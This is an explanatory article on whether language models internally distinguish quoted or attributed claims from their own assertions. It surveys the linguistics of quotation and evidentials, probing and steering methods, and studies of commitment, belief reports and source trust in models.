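# How language models internally separate quoted material from their own assertions

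## What quoting is, and how to look for it inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In a chat system, the model works from a single sequence of text that has several sources. A company writes standing instructions, a user types a question and pastes in an article, the article quotes a minister, and the sequence also includes the model's earlier replies. People who read such a transcript can usually tell who is claiming what without trying. They understand that the user doesn't necessarily agree with the minister, and that a reply which repeats the minister's claim to correct it doesn't endorse it.

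Whether the network's internal computation also separates quoted material from assertions is an empirical question. It matters in practice because a system that confuses quoted falsehoods with asserted ones may repeat them as fact, and a system that refuses every text containing a threat is useless to a moderator who has to sort threats. A model's behaviour is limited evidence, since it can get the right answer from some record of who claimed what or from a cue as shallow as a pair of quotation marks. Much of the research therefore studies *activations*, the vectors of numbers that the network computes for each token as it produces its output. What those vectors would have to record depends on what quoting is, which philosophers have debated since the logician Gottlob Frege wrote about it more than a century ago.

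### One sentence in four forms

Suppose an engineer named Maria declares a bridge unsafe. A newspaper can print any of these:

1. The bridge is unsafe.
2. Maria said, "The bridge is unsafe."
3. Maria said that the bridge is unsafe.
4. Maria said that the bridge "is unsafe".

In the first, the newspaper makes the claim itself. The second is direct speech, which presents the words as Maria's. The third is indirect speech, which reports her claim in words that may be the newspaper's. The fourth is mixed quotation, an indirect report that includes a few of her words.

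Philosophers describe the difference between the first two with the terms *use* and *mention*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives a pair of examples: "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about a word. Replacing a mentioned word with a synonym can make a true sentence false. For example, "bachelor" has eight letters, but "unmarried man" doesn't. The distinction is hard to define precisely. On some theories a speaker can mention an expression without quoting it, so quotation marks can't serve as the definition. A broad sense is useful for work on language models, in which using words means saying something with them, and mentioning them means talking about the words or about someone's saying them. In that sense all three of the newspaper's reports mention Maria's claim, including the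 one without quotation marks.

Mixed quotation doesn't fit the division neatly, because the quoted words belong to both categories. *Mixed Quotation* (Maier, 2021) starts from the observation that such a sentence is true only if the person made the claim and used those very words. The quoted words also keep the original speaker's point of view. In the sentence 'Mary said that fancy restaurants are "not my cup of tea"', "my" refers to Mary, not to the person reporting her words. So a few words within a sentence can belong to a different speaker than the rest.

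Even direct speech does not always reproduce the speaker's exact words. In *Unity in the Variety of Quotation*, Ludwig and Ray (2018) distinguish a strict form from a non-strict form that allows translation. On the strict form, someone who said "gorse" did not say "furze", although both words name the same plant. English Bibles use the non-strict form when they put English sentences in quotation marks and attribute them to Jesus, who spoke Aramaic.

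The four forms also differ in what the newspaper is responsible for. If the bridge turns out to be sound, the first sentence is false and the paper should print a correction. The other three are true if Maria said what they report and false if she didn't, whatever the condition of the bridge. Linguists describe this difference in terms of *commitment*, the degree to which a speaker stands behind the truth of a claim. *The discourse commitments of illocutionary reportatives* (Faller, 2019) treats commitments as public entries in a conversation's record. Someone who asserts a claim can be criticized if it is false and has to give evidence when challenged. A liar is as committed as an honest speaker, because the entries don't depend on what anyone privately believes.

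Reported speech involves two commitments, the original speaker's and the reporter's, and listeners can object to either one. If someone says "Henry said that he did all the work", one listener may dispute Henry's claim ("That's not true, he did a third of it"), while another may dispute the reporter's accuracy ("That's not true, he never said that").

This protection has limits. If someone asks why Louise is so tired, a friend may reply that Henry said she did all the work on the renovation. The reply only answers the question if Louise really did the work, so a friend who knew Henry was lying would be misleading people with an accurate report of what he said. A speaker can lend support to a claim without asserting it, depending on how she uses the report in the conversation.

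### Splitting up the speaker

The word "speaker" hides several roles, and the sociologist Erving Goffman gave them names. Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, distinguishes the *animator*, who physically produces the words, the *author*, who chose them, and the *principal*, whose position they state and who is committed to what they say. In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles. But a clerk who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator. When a politician delivers a ghostwritten speech through an interpreter, the interpreter voices the words, the ghostwriter composed them and the politician is the one whose position they establish. (The interpreter has some claim to authorship too, having picked the words of the translation.)

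A messenger combines these roles in another way. Faller points out that someone who passes on a mother's complaint to a daughter has to reword it, if only to fix the pronouns. The messenger is therefore both animator and author, although the complaint is still the mother's.

Stories need one more role, the *figure*, which *Participation* (2004) describes as a character depicted in the animator's talk. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a recording in which a woman, Ann, repeats a remark that her husband Don once made. Ann says the words, but Don composed them and is responsible for them. Ann also takes her own stance toward what he did by saying them. Figures can also nest. Goffman's example is a person who thinks that he said that he once lived a certain sort of life. The present speaker describes an earlier self, who described a still earlier one. Novels, legal judgments and chatbot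 inputs can contain just as many layers.

### Languages that mark hearsay in the grammar

An English speaker can leave out how she knows something, but many languages have a grammatical marker for it, called an *evidential*. AnderBois (2014), in *On the exceptional status of reportative evidentials*, cites the Amazonian language Tariana, where "José has played football" takes one of five endings depending on whether the speaker saw it happen, heard it happen, inferred it, assumed it or learned it from someone else. The last of these endings is a *reportative*.

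Cuzco Quechua, spoken in the Peruvian Andes, uses three small particles that attach to a word to mark the speaker's grounds for a statement. Faller's basic example is *para-mu-sha-n*, "it is raining". With =*mi* the speaker has the best possible grounds, such as seeing the rain; with =*chá* she is guessing; with =*si* someone told her. One speaker Faller recorded says, with =*si*, that they left him money, and then that no, they didn't leave him one sol (the Peruvian currency). This would sound absurd as plain assertion in English, but Quechua listeners hear no contradiction because =*si* marks the first statement as something he was told.

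Faller explains this with Goffman's roles. A plain assertion commits the speaker to the claim's truth and to having adequate evidence for it. With the particle =*si*, the speaker is committed only to having a report as evidence. The particle also requires that the principal (whoever is committed to the claim's truth) be someone other than the animator (whoever utters it), so that commitment goes to the source. If the speaker then denies the claim, the source is committed to "they left money" and the speaker to "they left none".

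The reportative doesn't express doubt, however. In another of Faller's recordings, a woman asks where a child is and is told, with =*si*, that he is in San Salvador. The person replying means this as an answer. Faller derives this from a general rule of conversation that people who notice a disagreement between commitments have to voice it as soon as they can. Someone who reports another person's claim and then doesn't dispute it therefore becomes committed to it too, though more weakly than if she had asserted it. The same particle can mark a claim the speaker rejects or one she accepts, and listeners can tell which from what comes next in the conversation.

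In Turkish, the suffix -*mIş* (the vowel changes to match the word) marks both hearsay and inference. AnderBois takes an example from the linguist Şener in which a speaker says *Sinan bisikletten düşmüş*, roughly "Sinan fell off the bike, it seems", and then adds "but in fact nothing like that happened". She can say this if she heard about the fall from a friend, but not if she inferred it from seeing Sinan get up beside his bike, because then the claim is hers alone. AnderBois found that speakers can deny a reported claim in this way in more than twenty languages, but generally can't deny claims marked with other evidentials. St'át'imcets, in the Pacific Northwest, looks like an exception, though he gives reasons to doubt that it is one.

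AnderBois also rejects Faller's kind of explanation. He argues that a reportative sentence proposes the claim for acceptance, like other evidential sentences, but that mentioning a report introduces another person, and a rich enough context lets listeners attribute the proposal to that person. He points to the wording of the denials, which nearly always include something like "really" or "it's not true". In Dutch, "Anneloes is said to be at home, but she's not" sounds wrong with the hearsay verb *schijnen*, but sounds fine if it ends with "but I don't believe it". Faller replies with denials without such wording from Tojolabal and Jarawara, taken from AnderBois's appendix. Her counterexamples weaken his case, but the Turkish suffix still supports it, because the same form gives two results when only the context differs.

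The dispute matters when looking for such distinctions in a network. If the marker itself assigns the commitment, a model could in principle track commitment by recognising the marker alone, but if context assigns it, recognising the marker isn't enough. Turkish evidentials, on which researchers have run experiments, are a good place to see the difference.

### Three questions that can have different answers

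We can now ask three things about any stretch of text: whose words it contains, who is committed to the claim, and how the speaker knows. In the simplest cases the answers go together, so they are easy to confuse.

| Case | Whose words? | Who is committed? | How does the speaker know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper asserts that the bridge is unsafe | The newspaper's | The newspaper | Left open |
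| The newspaper prints Maria's sentence in quotation marks | Maria's | Maria | From Maria |
| The newspaper paraphrases Maria | The newspaper's | Maria | From Maria |
| A witness swears to a statement that a lawyer drafted | The lawyer's | The witness | By having been there |
| A Quechua speaker uses =*si*, then denies the claim | The speaker's | The source | From a report |
| A Quechua speaker uses =*si* to answer a question | The speaker's | The source and, more weakly, the speaker | From a report |

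Here, an *attribution signal* is any difference in a model's activations that marks whose claim a span of text is. This mainly concerns the third column. An experiment can easily find a signal for wording, the second column, instead, for instance by comparing text in one person's style with text in another's. Such a signal would miss the difference between the newspaper's assertion and its paraphrase.

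A model's *own* assertion can be defined as unattributed text that the model generates in the assistant's turn. Chat systems mark turns with role tags, special tokens that label text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the assistant. The definition excludes prefill, which is text that someone else has placed in the assistant's turn, because the model didn't generate it. It also excludes attributed text, such as quotations, claims introduced by "according to the report" and the lines of a character in a story. Like Faller's commitments, the definition depends on the public record, so applying it doesn't require deciding what a model believes or whether anyone could sensibly blame it. Some cases are still borderline. "Experts agree that the bridge is unsafe" both names a source and endorses its claim, and an experimenter has to decide by hand how to classify such sentences.

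### Activations, probes and steering

A model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has an activation vector, which contains several thousand numbers in commonly studied models. The vector is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers so far have contributed. In the usual design, information flows only from left to right, so a token's vector can't reflect the text after it. If a text reads "The bridge is unsafe, Maria said", with no quotation marks around the claim, the activations over the first four words are therefore the same as in a plain assertion. A signal that the claim is Maria's could only appear at later tokens.

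To find out whether activations carry some property, researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier. It takes an activation h and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the sigmoid function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that p serves as a probability. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and leaves the model itself alone. Truth probes, which try to tell true statements from false ones, are the best-known kind.

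There is a simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations of each group and subtract:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

This difference in means needs no training. The *refusal direction*, which separates requests that a model refuses from those it answers, comes from the same recipe. Either kind of direction can also serve for *steering*, in which the researcher adds it to the activations while the model runs,

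h' = h + αv

with α setting the strength, and checks whether the output changes.

A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows how these are related and how they can differ. Suppose a model produces one activation at the end of each of four claims, two asserted and two reported. The probe has w = (4, −4) and b = −2. The means of the two groups are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the difference between them is v = (2, 1).

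| Claim | Activation h | w·h + b | Probe output p | Score along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | (5, 4) | 2 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Asserted | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Reported | (3, 3) | −2 | 0.12 | 9 |
| Reported | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.12 | −3 |

The probe classifies every claim correctly. The difference in means, v, is a mediocre classifier, since one reported claim scores 9 and one asserted claim only 2. This happens because both groups spread out widely along the diagonal, where the two numbers rise and fall together, and that spread affects the scores from v but not those from the probe.

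We can steer the reported claim at (3, 3) by adding a vector to it. Adding v gives (5, 4), exactly where an asserted claim sits, and adding an eighth of w gives (3.5, 2.5). The probe scores both points at 0.88, so it classifies both as assertions. But suppose the rest of the network responds only to the sum of the two numbers. Adding v raises the sum from 6 to 9, while adding an eighth of w leaves it at 6 and so doesn't change the model's behaviour. In that case, the probe perfectly separates reports from assertions along w, a direction that the model doesn't use.

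Something milder happens in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two jobs in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using truthfulness and sentiment as test concepts. They built a continuous family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

where Σ measures how the activations spread within each group and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives back the difference in means. A small λ discounts the directions in which the groups spread widely, and in the toy example it leads to the probe's direction as λ shrinks to zero. They scored each direction as a probe by the chance that a random positive example outranks a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing. The best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98, and the plain difference in means only 0.60 to 0.89.

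For steering, the order reversed. A hard enough push along any direction will disturb a model, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed its predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, although some directions between the two did better. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference in means than the direction that probed best was. Neither concept is attribution, so the percentages may not carry over. But it is probably still true that a good probe can be a poor direction for steering, which may be why someone who steers with one sees little change.

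### What a successful probe might have found

A probe picks up whatever separates its training examples, so one trained on quoted claims and plain claims can tell them apart by the quotation marks alone. The risk of this is greatest when the probe takes its activation from the last token, as in Sadeghi and Becker's setup, because the last token of a direct quotation is often the closing quotation mark. The verb "said" distinguishes the two kinds of claim nearly as well.

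Quotation marks are also a poor guide to who is speaking. Ludwig and Ray trace their modern form to the late eighteenth century, when printers and novelists were experimenting with ways to set off dialogue. Shops now use them for emphasis, as on a sign that offers "fresh" seafood. People can also quote without any marker. Goffman notes that someone asked what another person said can simply answer "Shut the window". These cases can test whether a probe responds to attribution. If it does, it should classify the sign as the fishmonger's own claim and the command as someone else's.

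A second worry, separate from cues in the text, is that a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a network with random, untrained weights and fed it inputs built from two hidden quantities. A linear readout recovered both quantities almost perfectly once the network's layer was about a hundred units wide. With enough random combinations of the input, some weighted sum of them matches each quantity closely. The rest of their experiments concern vision models, but the argument applies to any representation with many dimensions. They suggest, among other checks, training a probe under one set of conditions and testing it under another. For attribution, one could train on direct speech and test on indirect speech, which has no quotation marks.

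The more basic remedy is to hold the text constant while varying the attribution. The words "the bridge is unsafe" can follow "Maria said that" or "I can confirm that", and the experimenter compares activations at "unsafe" in both sentences. Since the claim is identical, its topic, truth and vocabulary can't explain a difference. The introductory words still could, because later activations carry traces of them. So a careful design also varies the verbs and includes pairs such as "Maria said that the bridge is unsafe" and "Maria said hello. The bridge is unsafe." Both contain "Maria said", but the claim about the bridge is attributed to her only in the first.

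How the experimenter defines the property also matters. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. Likewise, an experiment that looks for "Maria's claim" and finds nothing might have succeeded with "someone else's claim". A negative result applies only to the definition tried, in one model and at one layer.

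### Testing whether the model uses it

Even if a probe survives all of this, it shows only that the information is present, as in the toy example. To find out whether the model relies on that information, we have to intervene on the activations and check that behaviour changes in the specific way the information predicts. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, sets a useful standard. If a direction encodes the height of a mug, then writing a greater height into the activations should make the robot reach as if the mug were higher. For attribution, we could take a report of Maria's claim, push its activations toward "asserted", and ask the model whether the bridge is safe. If the model uses the signal, its answer should move from "Maria says it isn't" toward "no", which is how it would answer if the text had asserted the claim.

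Researchers have found in quite different settings that a model doesn't always use the information a probe can read from it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into separate features and ranks them both by how much a probe depends on them and by how strongly the model's output responds to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models of six sizes through eight stages of training and found that internal representations become readable before they have any causal effect on the output. A probe result from one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has come to depend on what the probe found.

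An intervention can fail because the model ignores the signal, but also because the dose was too small or the direction was badly chosen. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe identified without error whether an answer was true. Yet adding the probe's direction at small doses, up to 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, had no consistent effect on how often the model answered truthfully. Without the intervention, the model never answered truthfully in those trials, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

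When steering changes a model's behaviour, one alternative explanation is that the model was already close to changing. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with factual questions to which their models gave wrong and unstable answers. Steering toward "unknown" raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction, chosen to disturb neutral text by the same amount, raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. In the second model, then, steering in a random direction produced almost a third of the apparent effect.

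## Embedded clauses and evidentials: does a model register who stands behind a claim?

Researchers found a signal for quotation inside a language model in 2015, two years before the first transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), trained small networks to predict text one character at a time, some on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and others on the source code of the Linux operating system. One type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), carries a set of memory cells from each character to the next. At every character, the network updates the value c of each cell by the rule

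c_new = f·c_old + i·g

where f sets how much of the old value to keep, g is a candidate for the new value and i sets how much of g to add. While f stays near 1 and i near 0, the cell holds its value. It can therefore work as a switch that an opening quotation mark turns on and a closing one turns off.

Karpathy and colleagues coloured passages of text by the value of each cell and found one that stayed on inside quotations. It did so through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the network was trained directly only on dependencies of up to 100 characters. They suspect that the cell formed on shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones. Such a cell helps the network predict the next character, which sometimes depends on whether a closing quotation mark is still due.

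The cell's value is an activation, so this result is about the inside of a model, but the cell tracks whether a quotation is open, not who is committed to the claim. When two characters argue, it is on for both of them. It has nothing to respond to in "Maria said that the bridge is unsafe," which reports Maria's claim indirectly. It would presumably turn on for a shop sign offering "fresh" seafood, even though the shop itself is making the claim. Other cells in these networks turned on inside the strings and comments of program code, where usually nobody is being quoted. Karpathy and colleagues also only observed the cell and didn't change its value to test the effect on the model's predictions.

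### What "knew", "said" and "didn't think" tell a reader

A record of commitment would have to depend on much more than the verb that introduces a claim. Computational linguists study this as *event factuality*. *Neural models of factuality* (Rudinger, White and Van Durme, 2018) defines factuality as whether an event happened, and the task is to infer this from how a sentence presents the event. Small changes in grammar can reverse the answer. "Jo forgot that Bo left" implies that Bo left, but "Jo forgot to leave" implies that Jo did not leave.

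Three kinds of verb phrase matter most here.

| Sentence | What it tells us about the author's view |
|---|---|
| Maria knew that the bridge was unsafe | The author agrees that it was unsafe |
| Maria said that the bridge was unsafe | The verb leaves it open |
| I don't think that the bridge is unsafe | The author considers it safe |

Verbs like "know" are called *factive*. An author who uses one usually presents the clause after it as true, even when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "Maria didn't know that the bridge was unsafe" still presents the bridge as unsafe. The title of Jiang and de Marneffe's *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?* (2019) is an example in question form. Someone who asks that question seems to believe that Florence is packed, but someone who asks "Do you think that Florence is packed with visitors?" doesn't. The third sentence in the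 table literally denies only having a thought, but readers hear it as an opinion that the bridge is safe. If the subject is Maria, the opinion becomes hers, and the sentence no longer shows what the author believes.

*The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) tests how far such rules hold in ordinary text, using 1,200 short passages from the *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction and recorded conversations. Each passage ends with a sentence in which a verb such as "know", "say" or "think" introduces a clause, and that verb is negated or appears in a question, in an "if" clause or under a word like "might". At least eight people rated how certain the speaker was that the clause was true, from −3 (certain it is false) to +3 (certain it is true).

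Ratings varied even for clauses under the same verb, "know". Every rater gave +3 for "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds", as textbooks predict. But the average was −0.25 for "How do you know the baby was born here?", because the question casts doubt on the clause. When a dog lover said "I don't know that I would ever want a cat", all eight raters took this to mean that the speaker wouldn't.

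Whether the verb was factive explained only about 13% of the variation in ratings. Whether its subject was "I", "you" or someone else explained 12%, and the exact verb explained 23%. Raters also disagreed about whether the speaker was committed to the clause in about two thirds of the 982 passages that de Marneffe and colleagues analysed.

For studying attribution, these ratings have a more basic limit because they record only the speaker's commitment. "The bridge may be unsafe" and "Maria said that the bridge is unsafe" could both get a rating near zero, although only the second sentence has someone standing behind the claim. A model could match every rating without keeping any record of Maria. FactBank, an older collection of annotated news text, did record factuality relative to each source, but Rudinger and colleagues kept only the judgments relative to the author, as had become usual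 practice. De Marneffe and colleagues excluded passages in which only the final sentence was inside a quotation, because the speaker changes partway through. That was sensible for their purposes, but those passages would test attribution best.

### Predicting commitment from surface patterns

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, seemed to handle this task well. It reads a whole sentence at once, so its activation for a word can reflect the text on both sides. Jiang and de Marneffe, in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021), retrained it on seven factuality datasets to score each event from −3 to +3. The best version's scores for the CommitmentBank had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, but the correlation was 0.59 when they trained BERT on four other datasets and tested it on the CommitmentBank.

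The model's errors suggest that it relies on how an introductory phrase is usually used. In the training data, a clause after "I was convinced that" usually gets a rating between neutral and true, and the model learned to predict about 1 for such clauses. One sentence continues with "but it appears I was mistaken", so human raters gave the clause −2, but the model still gave it 0.98. Another speaker begins with "I do not believe I am being unduly boastful" and goes on to claim that very few ever needed amendment. Human raters gave that claim 2.3. The model gave it −1.94, apparently because "I do not believe" usually comes before something the speaker rejects, although here the speaker rejects only the charge of boasting.

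The model's errors on reported speech are harder to judge. On FactBank, 44% of its errors were events after phrases like "X said that", which trained annotators had marked as neutral and the model predicted as factual. The model seems to have attributed the source's claim to the author, as untrained readers often do. In one of the datasets, a news agency writes that Iraqi authorities announced "they had busted up 3 terrorist cells", and the untrained annotators scored the raid at 2.625 out of 3. The model had learned from ratings like these, which Faller's rule that an undisputed report leaves the reporter weakly committed would predict. It may only have learned how ordinary readers treat an undisputed report, so the FactBank errors don't show that it lost track of the source.

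The experiment also tests predictions, not what BERT's activations contained before retraining. Retraining adjusts the whole network to the task, so a good score could reflect something the network learned during retraining. The network could also score badly even if its original activations contained the relevant information.

### A nearly perfect probe

In *No, they did not* (2022), Kim, Yu and Ettinger trained a probe on the activations of six models without retraining the models. In every test sentence, a narrator reports a statement that contains an aside and then somebody's reply. In one, Marco says, "The nurse, who has interest in French cuisine, adopted a rescue dog," and Ellie replies, "No, he did not."

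Marco's main point is that the nurse adopted a dog, and the interest in French cuisine is an aside. The probe used each token's activation in a model's last layer to classify the token as main point, aside, or neither, which covers framing words like "Marco said". It was right for 99.9% of tokens in BERT, 100% in RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT), and between 99.2% and 100% in the other four models.

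Syntax is enough to explain these numbers. Every aside is a clause that begins with "who" and ends at the next comma, in the same position in one template. Kim and colleagues kept the tokens of each sentence together when they split the data, so the probe never saw part of a test sentence during training, but the training and test sentences shared the same structure. A rule that labels everything between "who" and the next comma would do about as well. The probe also had a hidden layer of 50 units, so it could pick up patterns a linear probe would miss.

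Even if the models had gone beyond syntax, the probe wouldn't have been measuring attribution, because Marco is committed to both clauses. If the nurse hates French food, Marco has said something false, just as he has if there is no dog. The probe separates his main point from his side remark. The third class comes closer to a boundary between speakers because the framing words belong to the narrator, but these words always appear outside the quotation marks, in fixed positions. A better test would keep the grammar the same and change who is committed to the claim. For instance, it could compare "the nurse, who Ellie says loves French food" with "the nurse, who Ellie knows loves French food", since the speaker vouches for the nurse's tastes only in the second.

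The models did much worse when Kim and colleagues tested their behaviour. In an earlier experiment, 77% of human participants preferred to object to an aside with an opening like "Hey, wait a minute" rather than a flat denial. All six models gave "No" a higher probability than "Wait no", whichever clause the objection was aimed at. Kim and colleagues also tested which verb the models would use in Ellie's reply, where "he did not" denies the adoption and "he does not" denies the interest in food. BERT and RoBERTa nearly always picked the verb that matched the main clause. The smaller distilled models, compressed copies of larger ones, mostly favoured "did" and "does", regardless of which clause that meant denying. Yet the probe could read the clause type from their activations almost perfectly. The information was available in all of these models, but the distilled ones seem to have made little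 use of it when choosing a reply.

### First-person and third-person beliefs

Most experiments on more recent models look only at the models' answers. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a test of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks about belief, knowledge and fact. Some tasks ask whether a statement is true. Others put the statement after "know", which should only be used with true statements, or after "believe", which can be used with true or false ones.

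The tasks about belief are very easy for a person. A user writes "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks, "Do I believe that?", repeating the claim. The answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true. When the claims were false, the models got 54.4% of these questions right. When the believer was a third person, such as "James", they got 80.7% right.

The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covered 24 models and found large drops in newer ones as well. GPT-4o confirmed users' true beliefs 98.2% of the time and their false ones 64.4%. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% on true beliefs to 14.4% on false ones. Both models are now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

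The result may partly reflect a failure of attribution, in which the model treats "I believe that p" as if it were simply p and then checks whether p is true. But a network that kept no track of who believes what should have had just as much trouble with James. Matching the words of the question to the words of the statement would work equally well in both cases, so it can't explain the gap either. Chatbots are usually expected to correct users who are wrong, so a model might answer "no" to mean that the claim is false, even if its activations correctly marked the belief as the user's. The scores alone don't let us distinguish this explanation from a missing attribution signal. A probe would favor the correction explanation if it could read the believer from the activations equally well on the questions the model got right and the ones it got wrong.

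### Turkish suffixes and trusted sources

KaBLE tests commitment with direct questions. Turkish allows a less direct test, because a speaker describing a past event normally has to choose between the ending -*mIş*, which marks hearsay or inference, and -*DI*, which usually goes with direct evidence or a firm commitment. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026), Karakaş and Şimşek asked whether the choice also depends on how trustworthy the source is.

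One study used sentences that attribute a claim to somebody else and leave the final verb blank. One sentence begins "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water", and its partner begins "According to the lady next door, the water". A separate group of people had confirmed that the official sources seemed more credible. This design is unusually well suited to studying commitment because both versions attribute the claim to someone else, so a difference in the endings can't come from the mere presence of a source.

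Seventy-five native speakers filled in the blanks. Among the answers that used one of the two endings, 67.7% had the "direct" ending -*DI* when the news came from a trusted source, even though people had only read it in a text message. The share fell to 51.8% when the news came from a less trusted source, a neighbour.

Karakaş and Şimşek then gave ten models an expanded set of 200 sentences in three formats. In the first, the model completed the sentence. In the second, the prompt also told it to use the past tense, and in the third, it picked between two given verbs. The models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and several often failed to produce either ending. The table gives the share of -*DI* for people and for three of the models.

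| Who answered, and how | Trusted source | Less trusted source | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, free completion | 67.7% | 51.8% | 15.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, free completion | 98.5% | 88.9% | 9.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, past tense | 97.9% | 84.5% | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, two options | 78.9% | 66.3% | 12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Turkish), free completion | 98.8% | 91.9% | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Turkish), past tense | 100.0% | 97.8% | 2.2 |
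| Gemma 2 9B (Turkish), two options | 60.0% | 44.0% | 16.0 |
| Orbita, free completion | 67.5% | 81.5% | −14.0 |
| Orbita, past tense | 76.0% | 57.9% | 18.1 |
| Orbita, two options | 91.0% | 84.0% | 7.0 |

Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models. This seems right for most of the models. Orbita, a Turkish model, even reversed direction when the prompt changed, though few of its answers in the past-tense format were usable. Several other models gave nearly the same ending to everything.

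The case against Google's Gemma 3 27B is weaker. Its answers shifted in the same direction as people's in all three formats, by 10 to 13 points. In the two-option format, where the correct answer is -*DI* for a trusted source and -*mIş* for a less trusted one, the models that answered scored 50 to 58%, close to chance. This is part of the argument for a gap between models and people, but human answers scored by the same rule also come out at 58%. The comparison is rough, because people saw fewer sentences and chose their own verbs. Still, the trust effect is a moderate tendency in people, so a model that followed it on every sentence would not be behaving like them. None of the differences in the two-option format was statistically significant after correcting for the number of models, but with only 100 sentences of each kind, an effect of human size would be easy to miss.

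Karakaş and Şimşek also looked briefly inside the models. They measured attention, the weights that control how much a token's computation draws on each earlier token, from the end of the prompt to the words naming the source. The amount of attention differed consistently between trusted and less trusted sources in Gemma 3 27B, but not in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, since a longer source phrase can receive more attention just by having more tokens. Attention also shows only where a model draws information from, not whether its activations record how far to trust it.

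### Nineteen ways to say that London is the capital of France

If a model registers who stands behind a claim, that should affect whether it accepts the claim. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with false statements in 19 styles. Some prompts state the claim directly ("The capital of France is London"), while others attribute it to someone ("My brother believes the capital of France is London") or cite the World Factbook for it. Others ask the model to suppose the claim is true, hedge it with "might", or phrase it as if speaking to a small child. Applying the styles to 3,462 facts gave about 66,000 statements.

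After each statement, they asked the model two questions, "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" Answering no and then yes counted as following the prompt, and answering yes and then no counted as keeping to what the model had learned in training. They left out facts that the model got wrong without the misleading statement. The score is the number of times the model followed the prompt, divided by the number of times it did either.

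On average across 16 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, belief reports like the one about the brother were among the least persuasive styles, along with hedges, rhetorical questions and counterfactuals. Appeals to authority were among the most persuasive, along with commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language and baby talk. The brother and the World Factbook are both outside sources, so the models weren't discounting every claim that came from someone else. They may have responded to the quality of the source, as the Turkish speakers did. But they may also have responded to the word "believes", which marks a claim as uncertain no matter who holds it. Du and colleagues varied one feature at a time, so they didn't test sentences that would distinguish these explanations, such as "My brother has confirmed that the capital of France is London" or "The World Factbook's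 editors believe that the capital of France is London".

Some further evidence suggests that sources matter in particular. The chat versions of Qwen3 followed the prompt at a high and fairly steady rate at every size for every group of styles except the one that names a source or marks a claim as hearsay. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models followed the prompt less often overall, which Du and colleagues tentatively attribute to stronger knowledge from training.

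"Suppose London is the capital of France" ranked as more persuasive than average, although it commits nobody to the claim. A model that then answers "yes" to the question about London may have been misled, or it may be treating the question as part of the exercise. The scoring counts both as accepting the claim, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model was misled. The ranking also compares each style with the average of all the styles. Comparing the brother's belief directly with the plain statement would better show what attribution does.

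Du and colleagues suggest studying how models process the different styles internally. Their material would suit this well because it presents the same false claim in many framings. A researcher could train a probe on plain statements and belief reports, then test it on appeals to authority to see whether it responds to the presence of another source or only to doubt about the claim.

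## A character's opinion and the truth: what probes of belief recover

Truth probes sort statements by whether they are true, regardless of who makes them. Researchers often describe the output as what the model knows or believes, but a probe that seems to reveal the model's own view might be picking up the view of someone in the text. Ordinary text is full of other people's opinions, and keeping track of them helps a model predict what comes next.

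### Finding truth without labels

Most truth probes learn from statements people have labelled as true or false. This works only for questions people can answer, and the probe may learn what people tend to believe rather than what is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, a property they expected few features other than truth to have.

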